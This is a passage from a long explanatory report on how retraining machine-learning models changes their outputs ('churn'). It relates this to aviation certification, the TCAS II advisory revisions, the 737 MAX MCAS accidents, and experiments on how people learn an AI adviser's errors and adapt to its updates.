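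A manufacturer could also average the outputs of several networks. Prastalo and Jablonka trained five networks on different resamples and averaged their outputs, which cut churn by 40 to 54% without reducing accuracy. Averaging five networks trained on the same resample did not reliably help, apparently because most of the variation came from the data. Running five networks takes five times the memory and computing time of running one. Five networks the size of one ACAS Xu network would still need only 65,000 multiplications, but five large image networks might be too large for the aircraft's computer.

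Prastalo and Jablonka's own method trains two networks together and penalizes disagreement between them. It cut churn by a median of 65% and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. But the strength of the penalty has to suit the network. When they applied the setting from their chemistry experiments to a large image network, accuracy fell by 26 points, and they had to use a much weaker penalty.

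Engineers can also restrict which weights change. They often freeze every layer except the last, which turns the features the network has extracted into an answer. Ricci and colleagues did this with a network already trained on ImageNet, and still found negative flips on 7.1% of the CIFAR-100 images after an ordinary update. Their margin method reduced this to 3.3% with almost no change in overall error. The headwind function shows why freezing most of the weights isn't enough to keep outputs the same, since retraining changed only its bias and still moved the changeover by two knots.

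A related method retrains all the weights, then moves each one only part of the way from its old value to its new one. If the old bias is −20 and the new one is −21, the halfway value is −20.5, which puts the headwind changeover at 41 knots instead of 42. Churn is then confined to headwinds between 40 and 41 knots, but the function gets only half of the correction learned from the new data. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes work by Schumann and colleagues in which this kind of interpolation reduced negative flips while preserving gains from the update. In a large network, averaging two unrelated sets of weights would probably produce nonsense, so retraining normally has to start from the old weights.

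*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* takes the more restrictive approach of leaving the answering model unchanged and adding a component that can only withhold answers. A cockpit function updated in this way could stop giving advice where it used to, but it could never change "left" to "right". It also couldn't correct a wrong answer, only withhold it, and withholding advice can do harm if the pilot was relying on it.

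Choosing a different starting version is less promising. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) proves that, on average, two models from the same randomized training procedure have equal churn against a later model. A manufacturer therefore can't expect fewer changes at the next update just by repeating the training and deploying the new model instead.

All of these methods make the new version resemble the old one, or make repeated training runs resemble each other, but neither kind of resemblance makes the model correct. Developers could avoid churn entirely by never correcting the model's errors. Prastalo and Jablonka point out that a model that is consistently wrong has the same low churn as one that is consistently right.

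### From benchmarks to avionics

If every input has one right answer, two versions of a model can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two versions that are each wrong once in 10,000 decisions can disagree on at most two of every 10,000. The benchmark networks were often wrong on more than a fifth of their inputs, so the 8% and 20% changes in the chemistry networks' outputs are no reason to expect a retrained cruise function to change that much of its advice.

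This limit does not apply where several answers are about equally good. If two cruising levels use almost the same fuel, retraining can switch the recommendation from one to the other, and neither would count as an error. Churn could then be much higher than expected from the error rates. The effect on fuel use would be trivial, but the pilot would still see different advice.

The experiments also used conditions likely to change many outputs. Ricci and colleagues trained every network in their main comparison from scratch because this produces the most negative flips. The resamples in the chemistry experiments shared only about 40% of their examples, whereas a manufacturer adding one year of flights to a ten-year archive would keep all the old data. But these experiments tested networks on data much like their training data. Prastalo and Jablonka warn that their measure doesn't show how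 stable a model is in unfamiliar conditions, such as an aircraft may well meet when an airline opens a new route.

An average rate can also be a poor guide for an individual pilot. Suppose engineers run both versions of the headwind function at every tenth of a knot from 0 to 100, or 1,001 inputs. The versions disagree on the 20 inputs from 40.1 to 42.0 knots, so churn is about 2%. A pilot whose usual route has a steady headwind of 41 knots would get different advice for most of the flight, while a pilot in lighter winds might never notice the update.

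### What aviation asks of a retrained version

AVSI, a research cooperative based at Texas A&M University, published its *AFE 87 Final Report* in 2020. Participants in the project included Airbus, Boeing, Collins, the FAA and NASA. One of the four main questions it examined was when a model needs retraining and how much, for example after a change to the sensors or to the structure of the network.

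AVSI recommends recertifying each new fixed version of a model retrained on service data before it goes back to the fleet, until the industry has more experience with fixed models. It also says developers should understand how training on new data may affect "prior performance and robustness", which is close to asking them to consider negative flips.

AVSI also gives a reason for keeping models fixed that the FAA, EASA and the standards committee do not give. It lists consistency of operation among the problems with changes after certification, because consistent behaviour is important for training and standard operating procedures. The same concern applies to a model retrained on the ground. Recertification may show that the new version is safe, but a crew trained on the old one could still have the wrong expectations.

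EASA's approach, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, calls for an impact analysis when the development environment or the computer that runs the model changes. The analysis determines which assurance objectives the applicant has to reassess, and the earlier approval does not automatically carry over. Retraining on new data changes the model itself, even if the computer and development environment stay the same, so it seems to warrant at least as much analysis. EASA also expects developers to document how they produced each version, which would help them tell whether a change in behaviour came from the data or the training settings.

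The FAA requires assurance of each new version and wants the effort to be proportional. Churn could help decide what is proportional, since a revision that changes 20 answers out of 1,001 probably needs less work than one that changes 300. But the number alone would not be enough, because a single change from a left turn to a right turn could matter more than all the others.

The FAA wants evidence on model characteristics such as expected error and sensitivity. These all describe a single version without comparing it with its predecessor. The versions in the 10,000-decision example could have the same expected error whether they disagreed on no cases or on 1,000, so these characteristics do not limit churn. A limit could still come from ED-324, which remains a draft, or from the requirements an applicant agrees with the authority for a particular function.

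An applicant could measure churn fairly easily by running both versions on the same recorded flights and listing every difference in their outputs. For a small network with a few numerical inputs, engineers might also treat the two versions as one larger network. A program such as Reluplex could then try to prove that the two versions never give opposite turns within a stated range of distances and speeds.

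## Airliner software changes and what pilots were told

Engineers have already compared two versions of an airliner system in much this way, although people wrote both by hand. The system was TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large airliners must carry. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. When that time falls below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, the pilot hears a resolution advisory such as "Climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by data link so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

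TCAS software is fixed and deterministic, and it has gone through several versions since the early 1990s. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has studied how pilots responded to some of those versions.

### From "Reduce climb" to "Adjust vertical speed"

Most TCAS advisories in Europe occur in an ordinary situation, when one aircraft is climbing quickly to a level 1,000 feet below another. The pilot intends to level off there, but TCAS projects the current rate of climb forward and detects a possible collision, so it advises a slower climb.

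In version 6.04a of TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system, the spoken instruction to climb more slowly was "Reduce climb, reduce climb". Some pilots apparently missed the first word and climbed faster. Version 7.0, which Europe required from 2000, replaced the phrase with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* (Arino, Vallauri and colleagues, 2007) describes how pilots kept making the same mistake.

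The new wording did not include a direction, so pilots had to get it from the display. TCAS marks the acceptable vertical speeds in green on the vertical speed indicator. The green area is above zero for "Climb", when the pilot pulls the nose up, and below zero for "Descend", when the pilot pushes it down. Some pilots had come to pull or push according to which side of zero was green. This habit worked for the simplest advisories, but not for one that limits a climb of 3,000 feet per minute to 1,000, because the pilot has to push even though the green area still includes speeds above zero.

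In March 2003, an Airbus A320 in French airspace was climbing towards 26,000 feet, with another A320 level at 27,000. The climbing crew received a TCAS advisory to climb at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, but they increased the climb to more than 6,000. The aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008) reports simulations showing that the level aircraft would not have received an advisory if the climbing crew had responded correctly.

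Several European airlines searched their flight data for responses in the wrong direction. Chabert and Drévillon report them in close to 5% of initial "Adjust vertical speed" advisories. Arino and colleagues report a similar share of all advisories, which would mean a higher rate for this type, because it made up only two-thirds of the total. Figures from one airline's A320s fit Chabert and Drévillon's version better. Fewer than 1% of crews went the wrong way when the advisory called for zero vertical speed, as it did in 32% of cases, compared with 4 to 7% when it called for 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute. The combined rate is roughly 3 to 5%.

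Arino and colleagues also estimated the danger. In 2004 and 2005 they knew of 15 wrong responses in France that took an aircraft through its assigned level, in 3.93 million flight hours, or 3.8 per million hours. On average the aircraft missed each other by 550 feet vertically and 1.06 nautical miles horizontally. They compared those distances with a near miss of 100 feet by 500 feet, and assumed one collision for every ten near misses:

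(100 ÷ 550) × (500 ÷ 6,441) × (1 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.0014

The result is about 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours, or one every 15 years in Europe. The tolerable rate for a catastrophic equipment hazard is one per billion flight hours. The calculation is crude because it depends on 15 events and an assumption about how misses are distributed. If misses were spread evenly from zero to twice the average in both directions, the estimate would fall to about 1.4 per billion, still slightly above the tolerable rate.

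### Why airlines could not train the problem away

Pilots continued to respond wrongly to this advisory after airlines improved their training and ran internal campaigns. Many training programmes had never included it, because instructors found it hard to predict what TCAS would do in a simulator session and could not reliably produce the alert, even though TCAS is deterministic. Pilots who responded wrongly often believed they were following the advisory, so they had no reason to suspect a gap in their knowledge.

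AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009) reports that an FAA representative, John Marksteiner, asked whether clearer explanations and better training could replace a costly software retrofit. He also asked how far the risk would fall if pilots slowed their climb or descent to less than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before levelling off. Slowing down would prevent many of the advisories instead of improving pilots' response to them.

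In comments that EASA published, Boeing blamed displays that showed the guidance only on the vertical speed indicator. Boeing's current aircraft showed it on the primary flight display, in front of the pilot, and the company knew of no similar problem on them. All the wrong responses that Arino and colleagues identified came from aircraft with vertical speed displays, which supports Boeing's view of the display. But those aircraft included Airbus, Embraer and several other types, and replacing all those instruments would have been expensive.

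EUROCONTROL's team proposed a single advisory, "Level off, level off", in place of the four speed limits. In May 2006, 14 airline pilots tried it in a simulator without knowing the experiment's purpose, and accepted it. In November, 19 pilots from seven airlines flew between Paris and Frankfurt in a more realistic simulator and received up to seven advisories, some from each version. Eighteen preferred the new version, and the other had no preference. The pilots responded to the old advisory more slowly and weakly than expected. One native English speaker went the wrong way until the other pilot gave a warning, so language was not the only problem.

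### Saved encounters and new failures

Version 7.1 also corrected the logic for reversing an advisory. In July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided over Überlingen in Germany. Both had been level at about 36,000 feet. The 757's crew followed an advisory to descend, while the Tupolev's crew had an advisory to climb but followed a controller's instruction to descend. Version 7.0 could reverse an advisory, but not while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in altitude, and these two descended almost together. Version 7.1 monitors whether each aircraft is following its advisory and allows a reversal in this situation.

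Barbara Chludzinski of MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared the two versions on about 8.4 million simulated encounters. She counted a failure whenever the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart vertically at their closest point. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator*, gives these results:

| Type of encounter | Failures that 7.1 removed | New failures with 7.1 |
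| --- | --- | --- |
| One of two TCAS pilots ignores the advisory | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both pilots follow the advisory | 0 | 23 |

The right-hand column counts the negative flips of a hand-written system. The change produced a large net gain, but the pilots in the last row, who did everything correctly, only lost by it. Most of those encounters began with an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute. While that aircraft was still slowing its climb or descent to change direction, the new logic wrongly classified the encounter as a chase and reversed the advisory unnecessarily. In 21 of the 23 cases, both aircraft also reported altitude in coarse steps of 100 feet, which is rare with this equipment. Chludzinski saw no cause for alarm. The simulation used encounters chosen to defeat TCAS, so the counts don't give the probability of failure on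 a real flight.

Small edits affected behaviour elsewhere in the system. The change to "Level off" removed 60 failures but contributed to 17 new ones, some because it shifted a later advisory by one second. An earlier draft of the reversal logic made matters worse for pilots who complied, and its designers withdrew that part. If these results surprised engineers who could read every line of the code, engineers retraining a network should expect surprises too.

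### How pilots learned of version 7.1, and what they did

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, lists two changes, the new "Level off, level off" advisory and improved reversals. On hearing the advisory, pilots had to level off promptly and not continue to the next flight level. NBAA (2012), the US business aviation association, advised operators to review the changes before flying with the new version. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, explained the reasons for the changes in its own bulletin. Two years after the first European deadline, ACAS II Bulletin's *“Level off, level off” RA* (2014) still used real events to explain that pilots must stay level until they hear "Clear of conflict" or another advisory.

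Pilots needed to know how to respond to the new words without having to memorize the 81 new failures, a list of which would have been useless in the cockpit. Airlines fitted the upgrade over several years, so a pilot could hear the old advisory in one aircraft and the new one in another. In the same situation, version 7.0 might permit a slower climb while version 7.1 told the pilot to stop climbing.

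It is surprisingly hard to establish whether wrong responses became rarer. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 initial advisories in a year of European radar data, assuming that every aircraft had version 7.1. They used thresholds from guidance that EUROCONTROL had written with IATA, the airlines' association. These are their results for "Level off", combining climbing and descending aircraft:

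| Time after the advisory | Advisories lasting that long | In the opposite direction | Followed correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 seconds | 759 | 42% | 43% |
| 12 seconds | 695 | 19% | 63% |
| 16 seconds | 624 | 11% | 64% |

Even the last rate of opposite responses is more than twice the old 5%, but the figures are not comparable. The airlines had used onboard recorders, whereas the radar system updated only every 4 seconds and estimated vertical speed with some delay. Pilots have 5 seconds to begin responding, so many may not have finished responding at 8 seconds. The 16-second figures are harder to dismiss, but they leave out shorter advisories, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Crews followed "Level off" correctly more often than "Climb", which they had followed correctly in only 14% of cases at 16 seconds.

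The simulator trials therefore give good evidence that pilots found the new advisory clearer, but the service data do not show whether it reduced wrong responses.

### ACAS X: new logic behind the same words

The FAA describes TCAS's successor, ACAS X, as replacing algorithms designed around scenarios with "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". The method is closer to optimization than to the supervised learning that regulators have mostly considered. Engineers model how aircraft and pilots behave, assign a penalty to each bad outcome, and have a computer find the action that minimizes the penalty in every situation. The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and stores the results in a table, which does not change in flight.

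Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system assigns a penalty of 1 to a near miss and 0.01 to an advisory, because unnecessary advisories disturb pilots and traffic. If the chance of a near miss is 3% without an advisory and 0.5% with one, the expected penalty is 0.03 for not alerting and 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 for alerting, so the system alerts. If engineers later raise the advisory penalty to 0.03, the expected penalty for alerting becomes 0.035, and the system no longer alerts. Pilots then get no advisory in a situation that used to produce one, even though nothing in the cockpit has changed.

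ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, uses the same vertical advisories as TCAS II version 7.1 and can use the same displays. It may issue an advisory at a different moment or choose a different one, and its developers aimed to reduce unnecessary alerts. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) proposed introducing ACAS Xa in European airspace, where version 7.1 had been the standard.

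This may be acceptable for a collision alert, because pilots should obey the advisory whether or not they expected it, and they already know what the words mean. But some pilots do try to anticipate advisories. A pilot who slows the climb near an assigned level, as Marksteiner suggested, is relying on an idea of what triggers TCAS. New logic could make that precaution more or less useful without changing the wording of the advisories.

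### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots at least knew that TCAS was there. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 NG, and were mounted further forward. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was high, the engine housings produced lift that made the control column too easy to pull. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

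MCAS began as a function for steep, high-speed turns. It activated only when the angle of attack and g-force were both high, and it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the tail has less effect, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now activate it. At 0.27 degrees per second, a full movement took about nine seconds. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

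The FAA's Flight Standardization Board evaluates what training pilots need for a new variant. Boeing wanted NG pilots to convert to the new variant without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff recommended presenting MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing function, Speed Trim, because they feared that calling it new would mean more certification and training work.

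In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the crew manual because, he said, it worked only far outside normal flight. That November, he learned that MCAS had been changed to work at low speed too. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about this change. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. The Board's 2017 report did not mention MCAS, and 737 NG pilots could convert to the MAX with a computer course.

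On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept trimming it back up. The aircraft crashed soon after he handed control to the first officer, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a crew with a third pilot in the cockpit had met the same fault on the same aircraft. They did not know about MCAS either, but they switched off the trim motor and landed safely.

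In November, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond, and Boeing then sent them a message that named MCAS. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew switched off the trim motor but could not turn the manual wheel against the air loads at high speed. They apparently switched the motor on again, and MCAS trimmed the nose down a final time. All 157 people on board died. Ignorance of MCAS can't fully explain this accident.

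### What investigators concluded, and what Boeing changed

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash. They included dependence on one sensor, incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the absence of MCAS from manuals and training, which made the failure harder to handle. The committee also found faults in maintenance and the crew's performance.

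In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to an uncommanded stabilizer movement. Boeing had tested their responses, but without the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in service. That reading also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

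The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The people deciding on training therefore lacked information about the system, much like the pilots.

MCAS behaved as its software specified and would have responded the same way to the same inputs. This consistency did not help a crew who did not know what the inputs were or that the function existed.

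The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also revised several emergency checklists. The FAA required pilots to complete training in a full simulator, including recovery from a runaway stabilizer, before flying the aircraft. The redesign probably gives more protection than the training, because a crew who forgot about MCAS could still hold the nose up.

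### What accident and incident records leave out

MCAS is the best-documented case of a flight-control function that pilots did not know about, but nobody can calculate from its two accidents how often undisclosed changes cause harm. Investigators study crashes closely but have no reason to study software updates that pilots did not notice and that caused no trouble, and there may have been thousands of those.

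Even serious incidents can go uncounted. EUROCONTROL predicted the reversal problem in 2000, and Chabert and Drévillon note that people found the dangerous events in Europe only when they looked for them. Wrong responses to "Adjust vertical speed" were also found only when people looked. A rise in reports after an update may therefore mean more mistakes or just closer attention. The ELAC software rollback of 2025 followed an event that sent passengers to hospital, and a milder event might have been mistaken for turbulence.

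These records also rarely isolate the software's effect. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction, the crew's decision and the reversal logic all contributed to the collision. The records are good evidence of how a change can mislead a pilot, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens.

### How a change reaches pilots

US and European rules divide design changes into major and minor. Under US rules, a minor change has no appreciable effect on matters such as weight, strength, reliability or operational characteristics, and any other change is major. Manufacturers can generally make minor changes with much less involvement from the regulator. EASA's guidance normally treats a change to level A or B software as major, unless it only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified.

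The classification settles who approves the change, and training is a separate matter. In the United States, a Flight Standardization Board compares the changed aircraft with one that pilots already fly and assigns a level of differences training:

| Level | How pilots learn the difference |
| --- | --- |
| A | Reading, such as a bulletin or a manual revision |
| B | Aided instruction, such as a computer course or video |
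| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems |
| D | Practice of manoeuvres on a more complete training device |
| E | A full flight simulator or the aircraft |

Boeing 737 NG pilots needed level B training to fly the 737 MAX. A bulletin about the "Level off, level off" collision-avoidance alert would fit level A. Smaller changes may never go to a Flight Standardization Board, in which case the manufacturer and the airline decide what to put in the manual.

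In Europe, the approval of an aircraft also covers pilot training. The manufacturer must supply operational suitability data, which set the minimum content of pilots' type training and identify differences between variants. If a design change affects those data, the manufacturer must update them and get the update approved.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, passed after the MAX accidents, requires manufacturers of transport aeroplanes to tell the FAA about any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function critical to control or changes the flight path or airspeed. They must also disclose later design changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must ensure that the manuals describe how these systems operate and what crews should do if they fail. These requirements would have covered MCAS, including the increase in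 how far it could move the stabiliser per activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

### A retrained network with the same display

Suppose a manufacturer retrains the headwind function, and the changeover moves from 40 knots to 42. The specification still calls for advice to descend when descending saves fuel, and the display has not changed. Probably nothing would require the manufacturer to tell pilots about the change.

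The function only gives advice, so the 2020 Act's disclosure duty would probably not apply. At level D, the software falls outside EASA's usual reasons for calling a change major. If the function is part of equipment approved under a US technical standard order, the manufacturer can make a minor change without further approval and keep the same model number, though it has to send the FAA revised data. An agreement like the one between Collins and the FAA could set stricter terms. A Board would have little to evaluate in the training, since a course that says "the function recommends descent when this saves fuel" is accurate for both versions.

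Section 25.1302 requires predictability, so an authority could reasonably ask how pilots will anticipate the new version, especially if their manual mentions 40 knots. If the manual never gave a figure, it would need no correction, which would make it easier to change the function without telling anyone.

A network that turned the aircraft by itself would receive much more scrutiny. The 2020 Act would apply, and the software would probably be level A or B. The manufacturer would have a poor argument if it claimed that new weights were only parameters within a verified range. That exception makes sense only if engineers have verified the behaviour across the whole range, and every weight could stay between −1 and 1 while left turns became right turns. The authority would probably review the new version, but the review need not result in anything for pilots to read. The manual's statement that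 the system turns away from conflicting traffic could still be true.

EUROCONTROL could explain the "Level off, level off" alert because people had chosen it for stated reasons. Retraining can change a model's outputs without anyone choosing which ones change, so the manufacturer would have to compare the versions before it knew what to tell pilots. Even with Chludzinski's list of failures, it took further analysis to produce a statement about aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute.

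## Experiments on learning a system's errors and coping with updates

A manufacturer that compared two versions and wrote a bulletin about the differences would still not know whether the bulletin helped anyone. Experiments are better suited to that question than service records, because a researcher can change one thing and keep the rest the same. But few of the relevant experiments involve pilots. In most, members of the public do a simplified task on a computer in one or a few short sessions.

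Many of these experiments also measure something slightly different from predictability. The participant sees the system's advice and then judges whether it is right, whereas a pilot who wants to anticipate a function must know what the advice will be before it appears. The two kinds of knowledge overlap, but someone could know exactly when an adviser goes wrong and still be unable to guess its next answer.

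### Learning when an adviser is wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game set on an assembly line, in which an AI adviser called Marvin classified objects of different shapes, sizes and colours as defective or not. The player could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Players could not identify the defective objects themselves, because the computer had chosen the rule for defects at random, so to make money they had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

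For one player, Marvin got every small circle wrong and everything else right. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later made a mistake on a small red one again. Most of the player's bad decisions came before round 45. Although Marvin's errors depended on only two features and the pattern never changed, the player took dozens of rounds to learn it.

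Players scored lower when the rule had two parts, for example when Marvin was wrong about red squares and also about small circles. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features per object increased, which gave players more possible patterns to consider.

The researchers then made the errors partly random. The table shows the four patterns they tried and how much a player would gain or lose on average by accepting Marvin's answer, calculated from the payments.

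| Marvin's error rate, objects that fit the rule | Error rate, other objects | Accepting, objects that fit | Accepting, other objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In every row, the best strategy is to press the button for objects that fit the rule and accept Marvin's answer for the rest. The share of players who chose correctly rose with practice in the first three conditions but stayed close to 50% in the last, although a player who knew the rule would have been right about 85% of the time.

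One likely reason is that errors were no longer a reliable clue to the rule. In the first three conditions, Marvin made mistakes only on objects that fitted the rule. In the fourth, it also made mistakes on other objects, and a player who tried to learn from those would have looked for a pattern that did not exist. The reward for trusting Marvin on those other objects had also fallen from 4 cents to 1, so players had less reason to try to learn the rule.

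How well players learn the machine's errors depends on whether those errors look random to them. Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can look random when the machine uses information the player can't see, because different cases then look identical to the player. The headwind function had this problem at a displayed 40 knots. If the results of the game carry over, pilots should learn a function's behaviour fairly well where it depends on things they can see, and may hardly learn it at all where it doesn't, however many times they fly with it.

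The experiment probably makes learning look easier than it is. The researchers hired 25 people for each condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. That would also have removed people who tried and failed to learn the pattern. The players also got feedback after every decision, whereas a pilot who ignores advice to descend may never find out whether descending would have saved fuel.

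### A better adviser and a worse team

The same group used Marvin to study updates. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports that an update could make the adviser more accurate and still lower the joint performance of the adviser and the player.

The payments in the game show how this can happen. Suppose that Marvin is wrong on 20 objects in every 100, all of them small circles, and that a player has learned this perfectly. The player presses the button for the small circles, accepts the other 80 answers and earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. An update then reduces Marvin's errors to 15 in 100, but they are now all on small squares. A player who carries on as before presses the button for 20 circles that Marvin would have got right, and accepts 80 answers of which 15 are wrong. The player now earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. (These numbers are invented, apart from the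 payments.)

Each of the 15 negative flips costs the player 20 cents, so the player loses 300 cents per 100 rounds until they learn the new pattern. Learning it would bring earnings up to 340 cents, which makes the extra accuracy worth at most 20 cents per 100 rounds. A player who still overrides the corrected answers gains nothing from them, and someone who has stopped accepting a certain kind of advice may take a long time to discover that it has improved.

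If a wrong answer cost 4 cents instead of 16, the same update would reduce the player's earnings only from 320 cents to 200. An update is most dangerous when errors have serious consequences and the user has good reason to trust the system in the cases that changed. Compatible retraining can reduce this danger by limiting new errors, as described earlier.

The calculation assumes that the player does not adapt, but real players eventually do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses data from an earlier experiment to separate inertia from learning in how people revise their expectations of an AI. After an update, people who haven't revised their expectations at all may need to hear that something has changed, while those revising them too slowly may need more practice.

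The finding about updates has been influential, but later experiments have mostly addressed different questions. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper from July, reports that even the basic comparison between kinds of error has been little studied.

### Noticing that something has changed

A player in the game loses money immediately after accepting a wrong answer, but people outside it may not notice an update at all. *What Lies Beneath?* (2025) describes an online experiment and a diary study of people using facial recognition to identify the subjects of historical photographs. Users had difficulty noticing when the underlying model had changed, although the changes affected their behaviour and performance. They also developed conflicting theories about what the system was doing. Pilots who share tips about a new aircraft could easily develop conflicting theories too after an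 unannounced update.

An update can also change a system's explanations without changing its recommendations. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had people judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would fail to repay their loans, with advice from a model that explained each recommendation. Halfway through, they "updated" the model. The recommendations stayed the same, but the explanations changed more for some participants than for others.

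Participants noticed the new explanations. There was no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often they took the advice, but in the loan task, where people had some knowledge of their own, their trust in the model rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations agreed with what they already believed. A manufacturer that supplied explanations with its function would therefore need to keep them stable as well as the advice, because pilots might otherwise lose confidence in a version whose advice had not changed.

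### Whether it helps to tell people what changed

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested several ways of showing people an update. Their participants watched an agent move around a grid, where it could collect coloured balls worth different numbers of points and had to avoid lava. They corrected moves they disliked, and the system then offered a new version chosen to agree with their corrections. This happened five times. The analysis included 280 people in four groups:

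- One group received only a notice that the agent had been updated, and had to continue with the new version.
- Another saw both versions on the grid where they had made their corrections.
- A third saw both versions on a randomly chosen grid.
- The last saw both versions on the grid where their scores differed most.

The people in the last three groups could accept or reject each update, and the researchers had told everyone beforehand that updates could make the agent worse. The researchers judged these choices by comparing the versions' average scores on 18 grids. When the new version was worse, people who saw the most different grid correctly rejected it 72.7% of the time, while people who saw the grid they had just corrected did so 42.0% of the time.

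The familiar grid was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that grid, but people didn't learn much from it about the others. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, rating the familiar grid 4.98 on average and the most different one 4.90, so a manufacturer could not choose between two kinds of bulletin by asking pilots which they liked.

For the headwind function, this suggests showing pilots what happens at 41 knots, where the old version advises descent and the new one does not. A demonstration at 30 knots would be accurate but make the versions look identical. However, the case where the versions differ most can be unrepresentative. An update might give a much better answer in one rare situation and slightly worse answers everywhere else, and a pilot who saw only the rare situation would get the wrong impression.

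Solomon and colleagues also measured whether people could choose the better version. The manufacturer and the regulator normally make that choice, and pilots have to work with whichever version is installed. To test whether a bulletin restores performance, researchers would need to let people learn one version, install another, describe the changes to only half of the participants, and compare the two groups' performance afterwards.

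Research on cars comes closer to this because manufacturers already send updates to driver-assistance systems over the air. Kim (2024), in *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, found that features shared by the old and new systems were associated with better understanding of the new one, while inconsistencies made it harder to understand. Trying a new collision-warning system made drivers more confident without improving their understanding, whereas trying a new system that helped to control the car improved their understanding but did not necessarily make them more confident.

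The first of those results is more worrying for aviation. A collision warning rarely goes off, so after a short trial a driver can feel familiar with it despite having seen very little of what it does. The St. Louis American's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, a feature that quotes a Toyota researcher, describes University of Iowa simulator studies of updates with and without consumer education. The project also produced a tool for designers to measure how much an update changes a system.

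There is better evidence that people benefit from being told a single version's weak points. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short statements about how well a model performs on particular kinds of case. Its 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The statements could improve their accuracy by helping them spot the model's failures and encouraging them to rely on it where it was more accurate than they were. An equivalent for pilots would be a note in the manual that the function often recommends too low a level when the forecast winds are more than six hours old. The note would need checking after every retraining.

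### Steady automation and missed failures

Consistent behaviour has looked helpful so far, but older studies found that another kind of consistency can make people worse at catching failures.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to operate a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the automation detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

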